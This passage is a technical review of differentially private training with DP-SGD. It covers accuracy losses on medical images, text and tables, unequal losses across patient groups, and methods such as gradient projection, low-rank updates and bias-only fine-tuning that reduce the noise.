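Methods that work on everyday photographs may not work on medical images, so Mokhtari and colleagues propose two medical datasets as standard tests. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays, and the task is to detect five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. One X-ray can show several conditions. EyePACS contains 35,126 retinal photographs for training and 53,576 for testing, and the task is to grade damage caused by diabetes on a five-point scale from none to severe. The researchers used images of 224×224 pixels.

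The performance measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. For a single condition, AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen scan with the condition higher than one without it. Guessing gives 50%, so 75% is only halfway between guessing and a perfect ranking.

The table gives AUC for the models that used no public data. The value of δ is 10⁻⁶ for CheXpert and 10⁻⁵ for EyePACS.

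| Model | CheXpert, ε = 1 | CheXpert, ε = 8 | CheXpert, no privacy | EyePACS, ε = 1 | EyePACS, ε = 8 | EyePACS, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet, linear classifier | 77.4 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 69.7 |
| ScatterNet, small convolutional network | 78.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| Features from random synthetic images, linear classifier | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 67.7 |
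| Wide ResNet from scratch | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |

Without privacy, the Wide ResNet is by far the best model on CheXpert, more than 8 points ahead of a linear classifier on ScatterNet features. With DP-SGD, it is slightly behind that classifier at ε = 1 and only 0.4 points ahead at ε = 8. It is the only model that learns all its features from the scans, but this gives it almost no advantage under DP-SGD. The other three models lose between 0.7 and 2.5 points at ε = 1, but they are much weaker than the Wide ResNet without privacy.

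On EyePACS, privacy lowers scores only a little, but the models are poor even without it. The best private model scores 63.7 at ε = 1, compared with 69.3 for the same model without privacy, and neither version would be much use in a clinic. Mokhtari and colleagues list 95.1 as the best published result without privacy, from a network pretrained on ImageNet. That result appears to be for detecting the disease rather than grading it in five steps, so the comparison is not exact. But the gap between 69.3 and 95.1 is so large that the model itself must be a major problem, not just privacy.

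The non-private model used for comparison can also be too weak to show any loss. Mokhtari and colleagues improved the ScatterNet with the small convolutional network by normalizing its features and changing the training settings, and it then scored 82.2 on CheXpert at ε = 3. The same type of model without privacy scored only 80.7 in the table because it lacked these improvements. A fair comparison would need a non-private model with the same improvements.

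### Separating the possible causes

At ε = 8, accuracy falls by about 1 point on MNIST, 14 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The number of values per image rises in the same order, from 784 to 3,072 to 150,528, but almost everything else changes too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of image size. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as the other two and only about 1,300 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The networks also get larger. Experiments that hold most of these factors fixed give a better idea of which ones matter.

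**Network size.** De and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with between 16 and 100 layers on CIFAR-10, all with a noise multiplier of 2 and batches of 4,096 images. At a width of 4, these networks have between 2.75 million and about 24 million weights. They continued each run to ε = 64 to see how accuracy changed, although that privacy guarantee is far too weak for practical use.

More weights can hurt or help accuracy at the same ε, depending on the rest of the training setup. When De and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the 16-layer network (WRN-16-4) was the most accurate at small ε, and some of the deeper networks overtook it only late in training. They suspect that noise made the deeper networks learn more slowly. When they averaged each image's gradient over 16 altered copies before clipping, the 40-layer WRN-40-4 was clearly better than WRN-16-4 by ε = 8, although its noise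 vector was 1.8 times as long.

**Training setup.** The choice of training settings can matter more than network size. At ε = 8, a basic version of WRN-40-4 reached 50.8% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images. De and colleagues raised this to 79.7% at the same ε with better normalization, larger batches and other changes that barely altered the number of weights. Settings can also cause large differences between research groups. When training WRN-16-4 with DP-SGD at ε = 8, Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 71.0%, while De and colleagues reached 79.5%.

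Given these gains, any reported loss may be larger than privacy itself makes unavoidable. The best results so far give an upper limit on the unavoidable loss for a given dataset and ε, and better training may still lower that limit.

**Difficulty of the task.** CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and number of training images, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten. De and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the same pretrained WRN-28-10 on each dataset. When they tightened the guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 1, accuracy fell 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, from 96.6% to 94.8%, and 14.4 points on CIFAR-100, from 81.8% to 67.4%.

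Input dimension cannot explain this difference, because it is the same for both. Parameter dimension can't either, since the larger output layer adds only about 58,000 weights to a network of 36.5 million. The difference probably arises because each class has only 500 examples instead of 5,000, and the classes are harder to tell apart. These networks were pretrained, so the numbers would be different for training from scratch.

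The linear classifiers on ScatterNet features give a rough idea of how the number of training images affects the loss, because they are the same size on both medical datasets. A ScatterNet produces 243 values for every block of 4×4 pixels, which gives about 760,000 features for a 224×224 image and 3.8 million weights for five outputs. At ε = 1, the classifier loses 1.5 points on CheXpert and 9.9 on EyePACS, which has less than a sixth as many training images. Mokhtari and colleagues also suspect that EyePACS has too few images for so many features.

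Something besides the number of images probably affects the loss too. The product Nε is similar for EyePACS at ε = 8 (about 281,000) and CheXpert at ε = 1 (about 224,000), so the earlier estimate predicts a similar ratio of noise to gradient. But the loss on EyePACS at ε = 8 is still 7.2 points. Either grading retinal damage is more sensitive to noise than detecting conditions in X-rays, or the estimate is too crude for this comparison.

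None of these comparisons varies only the image size. A direct test would train the same convolutional network on the same photographs at two resolutions, with the same ε and number of steps, and compare each private result with a non-private one at the same resolution. The ScatterNet would be less suitable because it produces more features for larger images. It produces 15,552 features for a 32×32 image and about 49 times as many for a 224×224 one.

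### Unequal losses across groups

The loss in accuracy can be much larger for some people than the average. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a classifier to predict gender from photographs of faces. When trained with DP-SGD, the classifier was much less accurate for Black faces than for white faces, and this gap was larger than in the non-private model.

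There are good reasons to expect this for small groups. Suppose 1% of the scans in each batch come from patients whose disease looks different from everyone else's. These scans can contribute at most 0.01C to the averaged gradient, while the noise stays the same. By the earlier estimate, learning what is specific to this group is like training on a dataset with a hundredth as many scans. Clipping can make this worse, because images the network gets wrong tend to have longer gradients, which clipping shrinks the most.

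The definition of differential privacy itself limits accuracy for the smallest groups. Suppose only one training image shows a certain rare condition, and training without it gives a 10% chance that the classifier will recognize the condition in a particular new scan. At ε = 1, training with that image can raise the chance to at most about 27%. With three such images, the limit on the increase is a factor of e³ ≈ 20, which is too large to constrain a 10% chance. Losses in groups of hundreds or thousands of patients therefore come from the training method rather than the definition, and better methods could reduce them.

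Berrada and colleagues tested whether private training lowers accuracy more for some groups of patients than for others, using MIMIC-CXR, a set of 377,000 chest X-rays. They pretrained a network on public photographs and then fine-tuned it on the X-rays, once with privacy at ε = 8 and once without. The overall AUC was 79.5 with privacy and 81.1 without. They grouped patients by combinations of age, sex and race, and measured how far each group's AUC was from the overall AUC, averaged over 20 training runs.

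The private and non-private classifiers had similar gaps between groups. The difference between the two classifiers varied more in small groups, but it averaged close to zero for groups of every size. Berrada and colleagues saw the same pattern on CheXpert, at smaller values of ε, and in networks trained from scratch on smaller datasets used in earlier studies. They conclude that private training does not inherently reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others, especially when the private model is nearly as accurate as a good non-private one.

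This may explain much of the disagreement with the 2019 study. When a classifier loses less than 2 points overall, losses can't differ much between groups unless some groups improve or the affected groups are very small. The result is less reassuring for a classifier like the Wide ResNet trained from scratch on CheXpert, which lost more than 10 points at ε = 1. Berrada and colleagues warn that groups may need to be above some minimum size for the result to hold, and recommend checking for unequal losses in each application.

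Two groups can also have equal AUC but unequal error rates. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks patients within a group, but a hospital has to choose a score above which a doctor reviews the scan. If training lowers all of one group's scores, its AUC can stay the same while more of its sick patients fall below the chosen score and are missed. The hospital would therefore also need to compare each group's rates of missed disease and false alarms at the score it plans to use.

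## Whether images lose more than text and tables, and why

A common explanation for the losses on images is that images are large. Written out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. An image has many more input values than other kinds of record.
2. More input values mean more coordinates for DP-SGD to add noise to.
3. More noisy coordinates mean lower accuracy.
4. Nothing about images makes up for this.

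If all four are true, private training should lose more accuracy on images than on text or tables. This reasoning has influenced which networks researchers study. Berrada and colleagues write that the worst-case result for convex losses led many researchers to expect private training to fail for large networks, which is partly why they concentrated on small ones.

### How many inputs images, tables and text have

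Images have far more inputs than most tables. A hospital's table might have 20 columns per patient, such as age and blood pressure, while a 224×224 colour scan has 150,528 values. A logistic regression that separates two classes using those 20 columns has 21 weights. With the earlier settings (σ = 3, C = 1 and B = 4,096), the noise in one step of its training has length 0.003, compared with 2.2 for a network the size of WRN-40-4. But a table that records the activity of 20,000 genes per patient has more inputs than a 32×32 photograph.

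Whether images have more inputs than text depends on how one counts the text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Google trained with DP-SGD. It reads 1,024 tokens at a time, so if each token counts as a single value, its input has far fewer values than a 224×224 image. But the model turns each token into a list of 1,152 numbers, so its first layer receives about 1.2 million values, nearly eight times as many as the image contains.

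The size of the input is also only weakly linked to the number of noisy coordinates. The two are unrelated in convolutional networks with global pooling, and mostly unrelated in language models, which apply the same weights at every position in the text. Vocabulary size matters more than text length. VaultGemma has about a billion weights, and roughly 295 million of them store the vectors for its 256,128 possible tokens.

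### Whether more weights lower accuracy

The clearest support for the argument comes from an artificial task in *On the Importance of Architecture and Feature Selection* (2022), in which models with different numbers of inputs solve the same problem. The problem was designed to have a single best set of weights, and every model reached 100% accuracy with ordinary SGD. With DP-SGD, models with 50 to 1,000 inputs approached the best weights much more slowly than models with few inputs. The larger models therefore needed more passes through the data, and so a larger ε, to reach the same accuracy.

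This suggests that a table with a few informative columns should be easier to learn from privately than one with many. However, the extra inputs in this experiment carried no useful information, while extra columns or pixels in real data often carry some. The result is also little evidence of how much accuracy real tables lose.

Language models provide the strongest evidence on the other side. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) used a private optimizer to fine-tune all the weights of models pretrained on public text. One task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At ε = 3, accuracy was about 82.5% with RoBERTa-base (about 125 million weights) and 86.4% with RoBERTa-large (about 355 million). They tuned the training settings on the smallest model of each type, so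 the settings did not favour the larger ones.

They also varied the number of trained weights in GPT-2. The task, from a dataset called E2E, was to turn a short list of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. The BLEU score measures how closely the output matches sentences written by people, with 100 as the maximum. At ε = 8, training all 125 million weights gave a score of 63.2. A method that trains about 150,000 added weights scored 63.4, although its noise vector was 29 times shorter. Another method, with about 10 million trained weights, scored 49.3, so the number of noisy coordinates did not determine the result.

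Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that larger models also lose less accuracy when trained privately. On MNLI at ε = 6.7, RoBERTa-base lost 4.1 points (from 87.6% to 83.5%) and RoBERTa-large lost 2.4 (from 90.2% to 87.8%). This is weaker evidence about the effect of noise, because they trained less than 1% of RoBERTa-large's weights and DP-SGD added no noise to the rest.

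The gradient measurements of Li, Liu and colleagues could explain these results, since most of what a pretrained language model needs to learn seems to lie in a few directions. But pretrained image classifiers also lose little accuracy. De and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained network on ImageNet and reached 86.7% accuracy at ε = 8, 4.3 points below the best non-private result at the time, and 83.8% at ε = 0.5. It would therefore be misleading to compare fine-tuned language models with image classifiers trained from scratch and attribute the difference to the type of data.

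### What VaultGemma needed

VaultGemma is a better test because it had no public pretraining. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and some documents appear in the training data up to seven times. Because the guarantee treats each copy separately, the bound for a sequence that appears seven times could be as high as ε = 14. Protection is weaker still for someone whose writing appears in many documents.

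The table compares VaultGemma with two non-private models, the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B and the older GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA, questions about social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
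| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scores between 3 and 29 points below Gemma 3 1B. Sinha and colleagues describe it as about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier, although GPT-2 is clearly better than VaultGemma at choosing endings. Privacy may not explain the whole gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older training recipe.

VaultGemma did much better than its billion weights might suggest. Its training used a noise multiplier of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 sequences, so by the formula σC√d/B, the noise in each step is only about 0.04 times as long as the longest possible averaged gradient. For De and colleagues' WRN-40-4 on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 1.7. By this measure, VaultGemma's noise is about 45 times smaller, even though it has over 100 times as many weights and its guarantee is nominally stronger.

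Such large batches were possible because the training data contains 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 13 billion sequences. Each batch is a tiny fraction of those sequences, so σ can stay small. A dataset of only 50,000 records cannot fill a batch of 518,000.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, had worked out how such a run should divide its computing power. They trained BERT language models with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights at 18 noise levels. From these runs they estimated the final loss for any combination of model size, number of steps and "noise-batch ratio", which is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient. A privacy accountant then gives the ratio for any ε, batch size and number of records. The VaultGemma team refined this method and predicted the final loss to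 within 1%.

According to these scaling laws, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one for the same computing power. This is partly because a smaller model leaves more computing power for large batches. But even with unlimited computing power, making a model larger stops helping at some size when ε is modest. With 100 million records and ε = 1, that size is about 114 million weights. To train a billion weights well, McKenna and colleagues suggest using records from a billion people and an ε of about 10.

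More weights can therefore be a disadvantage when the number of records and ε are fixed, which is a premise of the argument about images. But the limit depends heavily on the number of records, and it also applies to text.

### Text and images trained from scratch

Text also suffers badly when there are few records and no pretraining. Li, Tramèr and colleagues trained GPT-2 from random weights on E2E, which has just over 40,000 training examples. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, point out how large the difference is:

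| BLEU score on E2E | Without privacy | ε = 8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on public text | 69.5 | 63.2 | 6.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 65.7 | 24.3 | 41.5 |

Pretraining adds less than 4 points without privacy and about 39 with it. With privacy, the model trained from scratch loses 63% of its score, while WRN-40-4 loses about 15% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a similar number of records and the same ε. The two measures are not equivalent, and GPT-2 is a much larger network that generates sentences rather than choosing one of ten classes. Still, private training can clearly cause large losses on text.

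The closest to a direct comparison is by Ertan and van Dijk, who used the same training software for images and text. Their text dataset, AG News, contains news articles in four topics, and SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits. All the networks started from random weights, and the images were 32×32. The table gives the networks' accuracy after 25 passes through the data with batches of 512 records.

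| Dataset | Training records | Network | Without privacy | With DP-SGD | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (images) | 604,388 | WRN-28-10 | 97.4% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| AG News (text) | 120,000 | Transformer, 12 million weights | 91.1% | 85.2% | 5.9 |
| AG News (text) | 120,000 | Transformer, 136 million weights | 90.2% | 82.7% | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 50,000 | ResNet-18 | 79.5% | 61.9% | 17.6 |
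| CIFAR-100 (images) | 50,000 | ResNet-34 | 46.9% | 18.3% | 28.6 |

The losses differ more among the three image datasets than between images and text. They are smaller on datasets with more training examples per class: roughly 60,000 for SVHN, 30,000 for AG News, 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. Input size can't explain why accuracy falls so much less on SVHN than on CIFAR-100, because their images are the same size.

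These runs show how networks respond to noise, but none gave useful privacy. The noise multipliers were only 0.27 to 0.33, and ε was always at least 175. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and larger datasets had more training steps. Some results were unstable. With batches of 256, the largest text network scored 27% after ten passes, close to chance, and 76% in a separate run with 25 passes.

The ranking also depends on how one measures the loss of accuracy. SVHN loses the fewest percentage points, but its error rate rises from 2.6% to 6.8%, the largest relative increase in the table.

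### Learning features from pixels

If input size is not the main problem, images may be harder because a network has to learn to combine pixels into edges, textures and shapes before it can classify the image. A single pixel is almost useless for predicting a diagnosis, unlike a column such as blood pressure, which is already meaningful.

The best evidence that having to learn features lowers accuracy under differential privacy comes from Tramèr and Boneh's *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, a linear classifier on fixed ScatterNet features reached 67.0% accuracy, while the best convolutional network that learned its own features reached 59.2%. The network had more weights (551,000 against 155,000), but shrinking it to 168,000 made little difference. On MNIST, the linear classifier was more accurate even though it had more weights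 than the network (40,000 against 26,000).

To find the cause, they trained the CIFAR-10 models with and without noise, at a high and a low learning rate. At the high rate, all models learned quickly without noise, but noise did great damage. At the low rate, noise made little difference, but the convolutional network learned slowly even without it, while the ScatterNet classifier still learned quickly. Private training thus seems to require small steps, which is a problem when a network has to learn features from scratch and the privacy budget limits the number of steps.

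This could explain why images lose more accuracy than simple tables, but not why they would lose more than text. A language model that starts from random weights also has to learn what its tokens mean, as the result on E2E illustrates.

### Small private datasets

Tramèr and Boneh also tested how many more images the convolutional network would need to beat the ScatterNet features. They added up to 500,000 similar small photographs to CIFAR-10 and trained on 10,000 to 550,000 images at ε = 3. The network needed about ten times as many images as CIFAR-10 provides. A larger dataset allows more training steps at the same ε and noise level, which makes up for slow learning.

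The factor of ten is specific to the network and training methods they used. De and colleagues' WRN-40-4, trained on only the original 50,000 images, later slightly beat the best ScatterNet model at ε = 3. The privacy guarantee for the enlarged dataset is slightly overstated, because a model trained on CIFAR-10 labeled the extra photographs.

Dataset size probably explains a good part of the difference between published results for images and text. There are billions of sequences of public text, while CheXpert and EyePACS have at most a few hundred thousand images. This difference in size comes from the available datasets rather than from images themselves, so a hospital with 35,000 written reports would have much the same problem.

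### Noise early in training

Ganesh and colleagues propose that training a deep network has two stages. Training first has to reach a good "basin", a region of weights around a low point of the loss, and then move towards the lowest point inside it. They suspect that noise does most harm in the first stage, when it can steer training into a worse basin.

They constructed a problem in which this provably happens. The learner must find the right region in p⁴ dimensions and then the lowest point in p further dimensions. With p² private records and ε = 1, the error in the first stage is of order √(p⁴)/p² = 1, which does not shrink as p grows. Without privacy, the error does not depend on the dimension, so p public records are enough for the first stage, though too few for the second. Using the public records for the first stage and the private ones for the second reduces the excess loss to about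 1/p. For p = 100, the first stage has 100 million dimensions, yet 100 public and 10,000 private records are enough.

To see whether real networks behave this way, the researchers treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and trained on them for 200 passes in total, varying how many came before the private training and how many after. Accuracy was highest when all the public training came first. This fits the hypothesis, but overfitting could also explain it, since a network that finishes with many passes over only 2,000 images may overfit to them.

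A second experiment avoids this problem by using only private data. The researchers reduced the noise during either the first or the last pass and kept the total ε the same.

| ε | Less noise in the first pass | Less noise in the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | 46.3% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 48.0% |
| 8 | 54.0% | 52.0% |

Early noise does more harm, but the difference is at most 2 points, and at ε = 1 it is about the size of the variation between runs. The networks were also far less accurate than those of De and colleagues, so the effect might differ in a well-tuned network.

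Ganesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in speech recognition. They trained one model without privacy, one privately from scratch, and one privately after non-private pretraining on 10% of the recordings. The pretrained model ended up in the same basin as the non-private one, while the model trained privately from scratch landed in a different basin, more than twice as far from the non-private model. Fragile early training therefore looks like a problem for deep networks in general, including those trained on images.

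### Batch normalization and public data

Convolutional image classifiers usually rely on batch normalization and have to do without it under DP-SGD, while language models normally use normalization methods that treat each record separately. But the lack of batch normalization can't explain most of the loss on images. Ertan and van Dijk used none in any of their networks, private or not, and ResNet-18 still lost 17.6 points on CIFAR-10 when trained privately.

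Suitable public data may also be harder to find for some kinds of images. Web text covers many subjects and writing styles, but ordinary photographs look little like retinal scans. Ganesh and colleagues warn that the public data available in practice can be very different from the private data.

Tramèr and Boneh's results suggest that the choice of public data affects accuracy about as much with privacy as without it. A linear classifier on features learned from CIFAR-100 reached 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, compared with 84% without privacy. Features learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs raised these figures to 92.7% and 95%. Even public data unlike the private data can help. Berrada and colleagues pretrained an X-ray classifier on photographs, and it lost little accuracy to privacy. A lack of public data would matter most for unusual images that share few features with photographs.

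Images also have advantages that probably offset some of the disadvantage of their size. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so fixed filters such as those in a ScatterNet can extract useful features without any training. Flipping or shifting a photograph rarely changes what it shows, so training on altered copies, as De and colleagues did, can help without weakening the privacy guarantee. Reordering the words in a sentence is much more likely to change its meaning.

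### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to compare private image, text and table classifiers with the same method, ε and number of records. None appears to train image classifiers from scratch while changing only the resolution, either. Two experiments come close to isolating the effect of resolution, but their results suggest opposite conclusions.

*Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022) reports that enlarging CIFAR images from 32×32 to 256×256 made pretrained classifiers much more accurate, even though the larger images had 64 times as many input values. Enlarging the images added no information, but it probably made them suit the pretrained network better. Accuracy also rose without privacy, so the experiment does not measure how much accuracy is lost to privacy at each size.

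*DPImageBench* (2025), the paper behind Gong's comparison of private image generators, reports the opposite for synthetic faces. When the resolution rose from 32×32 to 128×128, the average accuracy of classifiers trained on the synthetic images fell from 84.0% to 65.6%. The paper attributes the drop to larger generators and longer training, which both make DP-SGD harder. The method that only queries public models lost the least accuracy. However, generating a larger image is harder in itself, so the result is only weak evidence about classifying larger images.

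On present evidence, images are probably harder to learn with differential privacy than tables with a few informative columns, at least when a network has to learn from tens of thousands of photographs without public data. There is no good evidence that images are harder than text. Private training on either can lose a lot of accuracy when it starts from random weights on a small dataset, but it loses little after suitable pretraining.

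A decisive test would need image, text and table datasets with the same number of records and classes, one record per person, and tasks on which non-private accuracy improves at a similar rate as data is added. Researchers would train networks of equal size from scratch, tune them equally well, and repeat the runs at several values of ε. They would measure how many times more records the private model needs to match the non-private one, which is a better measure than points of accuracy. If that number were consistently larger for images, it would show that images lose more than text and tables. Repeating the test with smaller and larger networks would show whether the number of weights was the reason.

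## Adding noise to fewer coordinates

DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate of the gradient, including those where the gradient is almost zero. If a step changes only k of the d weights, the noise vector is shorter by a factor of √(d/k) and ε stays the same. However, the step also loses the part of the gradient in the other d − k coordinates. The methods below choose what to keep in different ways, and some use some of the privacy budget or need public data to choose.

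### When leaving coordinates out helps

Let g be the length of the averaged clipped gradient, r the length of the part that a restricted step discards, and v = σC/B the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate. As an estimate of the gradient, an ordinary step has an expected squared error of dv². A step restricted to k coordinates has an error of r² + kv². Zhang and Xie compare the two and conclude that the restriction helps if

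$$r^2<(d-k)\,v^2 ,$$

that is, if the discarded squared gradient is smaller than the squared noise it would have come with.

They also measured how unevenly gradients spread over the coordinates. The 10% of coordinates with the largest squared gradients held 86.4% of the total. Keeping only those coordinates discards 13.6% of g², so the condition becomes 0.136g² < 0.9dv². It holds when the gradient is less than about 2.6 times as long as the full noise vector. For a random 10% of coordinates, it holds only when the gradient is shorter than the noise vector.

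The table applies this to one step of WRN-16-4 with σ = 3, C = 1 and B = 4,096, assuming a gradient of length 0.3 that is equally concentrated. The last column uses the earlier bound from optimisation theory to give the guaranteed progress at the best learning rate, as a share of the progress without noise or restriction.

| Weights updated | Squared gradient discarded | Squared noise | Total squared error | Progress |
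|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 5.8% |
| Best 10% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 30% |
| Random 10% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.6% |
| None | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0% |

Updating no coordinates gives the lowest total error whenever the noise vector is longer than the gradient, which is common when large networks are trained privately. But total error measures how closely the noisy gradient matches the true one before the learning rate scales it down, and in training a small learning rate limits the harm from noise.

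By the progress measure, updating only the best 10% of the weights makes about five times as much progress as updating all of them, while updating a random 10% makes a tenth as much. When noise dominates, restricting the update to k of the d coordinates increases progress only if the square of their share of the squared gradient norm exceeds k/d. A good choice of coordinates therefore matters much more than the criterion suggests. Choosing the best coordinates directly from the private gradients would leak information, so a method has to find them some other way.

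### Directions found from public data

A step can also keep k directions that each combine many coordinates. Zhou, Wu and Banerjee (2020), in *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension*, find such directions with a small public dataset. At every step, their method

1. computes the gradients of the public examples at the current weights;
2. finds the k perpendicular directions that capture these gradients best;
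3. computes a noisy gradient from the private data, as in DP-SGD;
4. keeps only the part of the noisy gradient that lies in the k directions.

The last step is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee doesn't change. In one experiment the network had about 130,000 weights and the public dataset had 100 images, which can supply at most 100 directions. Projection onto 100 directions would make the noise 36 times shorter.

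For convex losses, Zhou and colleagues prove an error bound with a privacy term of order k/(nε). DP-SGD's worst-case bound is of order √d/(nε), so their bound is better only if k is below √d, which is about 360 for this network. A second term in their bound accounts for errors in the directions and shrinks as the public dataset grows. Zhou and colleagues report substantial accuracy gains at small ε.

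The useful directions change as the weights change, so the method recomputes them at every step. The public examples have to resemble the private ones closely, and in these experiments they came from the same dataset. A hospital would need perhaps 100 patients who agree to make their scans public. Finding the directions from private data would remove the need for public examples, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the private methods they know of have an error that grows as √d, which brings back the original problem.

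Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Let Privacy Overbill Utility*, introduce gradient embedding perturbation (GEP), which splits each private gradient into its part in the public directions and a residual. GEP clips the two parts separately, adds noise to both and recombines them. Keeping the residual avoids the systematic error of a plain projection. The noise on the residual still grows as √d, but GEP reduces it by giving the residual a lower clipping threshold. By default, their code, *Gradient Embedding Perturbation* (2021), uses 1,000 directions and 2,000 auxiliary images, which can come from a different dataset. GEP reached 74.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

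The residual appears too large to ignore. Xiao and colleagues computed the gradients of individual CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet22 with 291,898 weights. They used 1,000 images to find the most important coordinates and directions, then tested these on 1,000 others. Neither a small set of coordinates nor a small set of directions captured the individual gradients well. This is compatible with the 86.4% figure, which describes gradients averaged over batches. But DP-SGD clips individual gradients, so a projection that suits the average can still discard much of each image's gradient.

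Xiao and colleagues therefore also keep the residual, and they extended their result on unequal limits to groups of directions. If group j has r_j directions and a clipping threshold c_j, the noise length is proportional to the sum of c_j√r_j over the groups. For example, if 1,000 of the 291,898 directions have a threshold of 0.8 and the residual has a threshold of 0.6, the noise is 65% as long as under a single threshold of 1. If a threshold of 0.2 were enough for the residual, with 0.98 for the main directions, the noise would be 26% as long. Together with a scheme that samples coordinates as well as images, this kind of clipping gave 69.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 and 81.6% at ε = 8. De and colleagues' WRN-40-4, which has about 30 times as many weights, reached 65.9% and 81.4%.

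Better training settings have since removed most of GEP's advantage on CIFAR-10. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent*, trained GEP and DP-SGD with the same large batches, data augmentation and weight averaging. GEP was less than 1 point ahead on CIFAR-10 at every ε from 1 to 8, and up to about 3 points ahead on SVHN and on UTKFace, a set of face photographs. DP-SGD reached 80.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, well above GEP's original result. Gong and Li (2025), in *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data*, found GEP no better than DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 to 3, although it helped on film reviews. They used batches of only 64 examples, which is small for private training.

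### Low-rank updates

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a weight matrix with a million entries. *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization* (2021) describes a way to train such a matrix through two thin matrices of sizes 1,000×r and r×1,000. With r = 16, the thin matrices together have 32,000 entries, so the norm of the noise vector is 5.6 times smaller.

After a warm-up, the algorithm finds the r most important directions in which the weight matrix has changed so far and uses them to define the thin matrices. The algorithm then computes each example's gradient for the thin matrices only, clips it, adds noise, and converts the result into an update of the full matrix. The full matrix can have any rank, because only the change at each step has to be low rank. A smaller r means less noise but a worse approximation of the gradient.

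This needs no public data, and reusing past updates doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because they already contain noise. But the noise can hide the useful directions. With the earlier noise of 0.0007 per weight and a constant learning rate, the noise from 100 steps adds up to a matrix that can multiply an input's length by up to about 0.46. A steady gradient component of length 0.01 adds up to 1 over the same steps, so it would stand out. A component that changed direction every few steps would probably stay hidden.

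A related fine-tuning method keeps the pretrained matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. This may save computation more than it improves accuracy. In Li, Tramèr and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2, a method of this kind scored about the same as training all the weights.

### Training only the biases

Most layers compute z = Wx + b, where x is the input, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants called biases. In *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) start from a pretrained network and train only the biases, which make up about 0.1% of the parameters. The noise vector is then about 32 times shorter than if every parameter were trainable.

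Training only b also takes much less computation. The gradient for W is the gradient for z multiplied by the layer's input, so DP-SGD normally has to keep or recompute the inputs of every example. The gradient for b is the gradient for z, so it doesn't require those inputs. Bu and colleagues report that their method runs 2 to 30 times faster than private fine-tuning of all the weights, uses 2 to 8 times less memory, and matches the best private accuracy.

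The choice to train only the biases is fixed in advance, so it uses no privacy budget. This restriction works only if the pretrained network already computes useful features, because biases can shift a layer's outputs but can't change how it combines its inputs.

### Random and learned choices of coordinates

Choosing weights at random also uses no privacy budget, and it works with any network. Zhu and Blaschko proposed discarding randomly chosen coordinates of each gradient before adding noise. A random 10% of coordinates keeps only about 10% of the gradient's squared norm. Clipping after the selection allows a lower threshold, because the remaining gradients are shorter, but by the progress bound the method can at best match ordinary DP-SGD.

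Zhang and Xie developed TP-TopK to make a better choice without public data. It trains in two phases.

1. In the warm-up phase, the algorithm runs ordinary DP-SGD on all weights. For each coordinate, it averages the squared noisy gradient over the steps and subtracts the known noise variance v². The result is a score that estimates the squared true gradient.
2. In the main phase, the algorithm continues from the same weights but trains only the k coordinates with the highest scores. It removes the other coordinates from each example's gradient, clips what remains, and adds noise to the k coordinates only.

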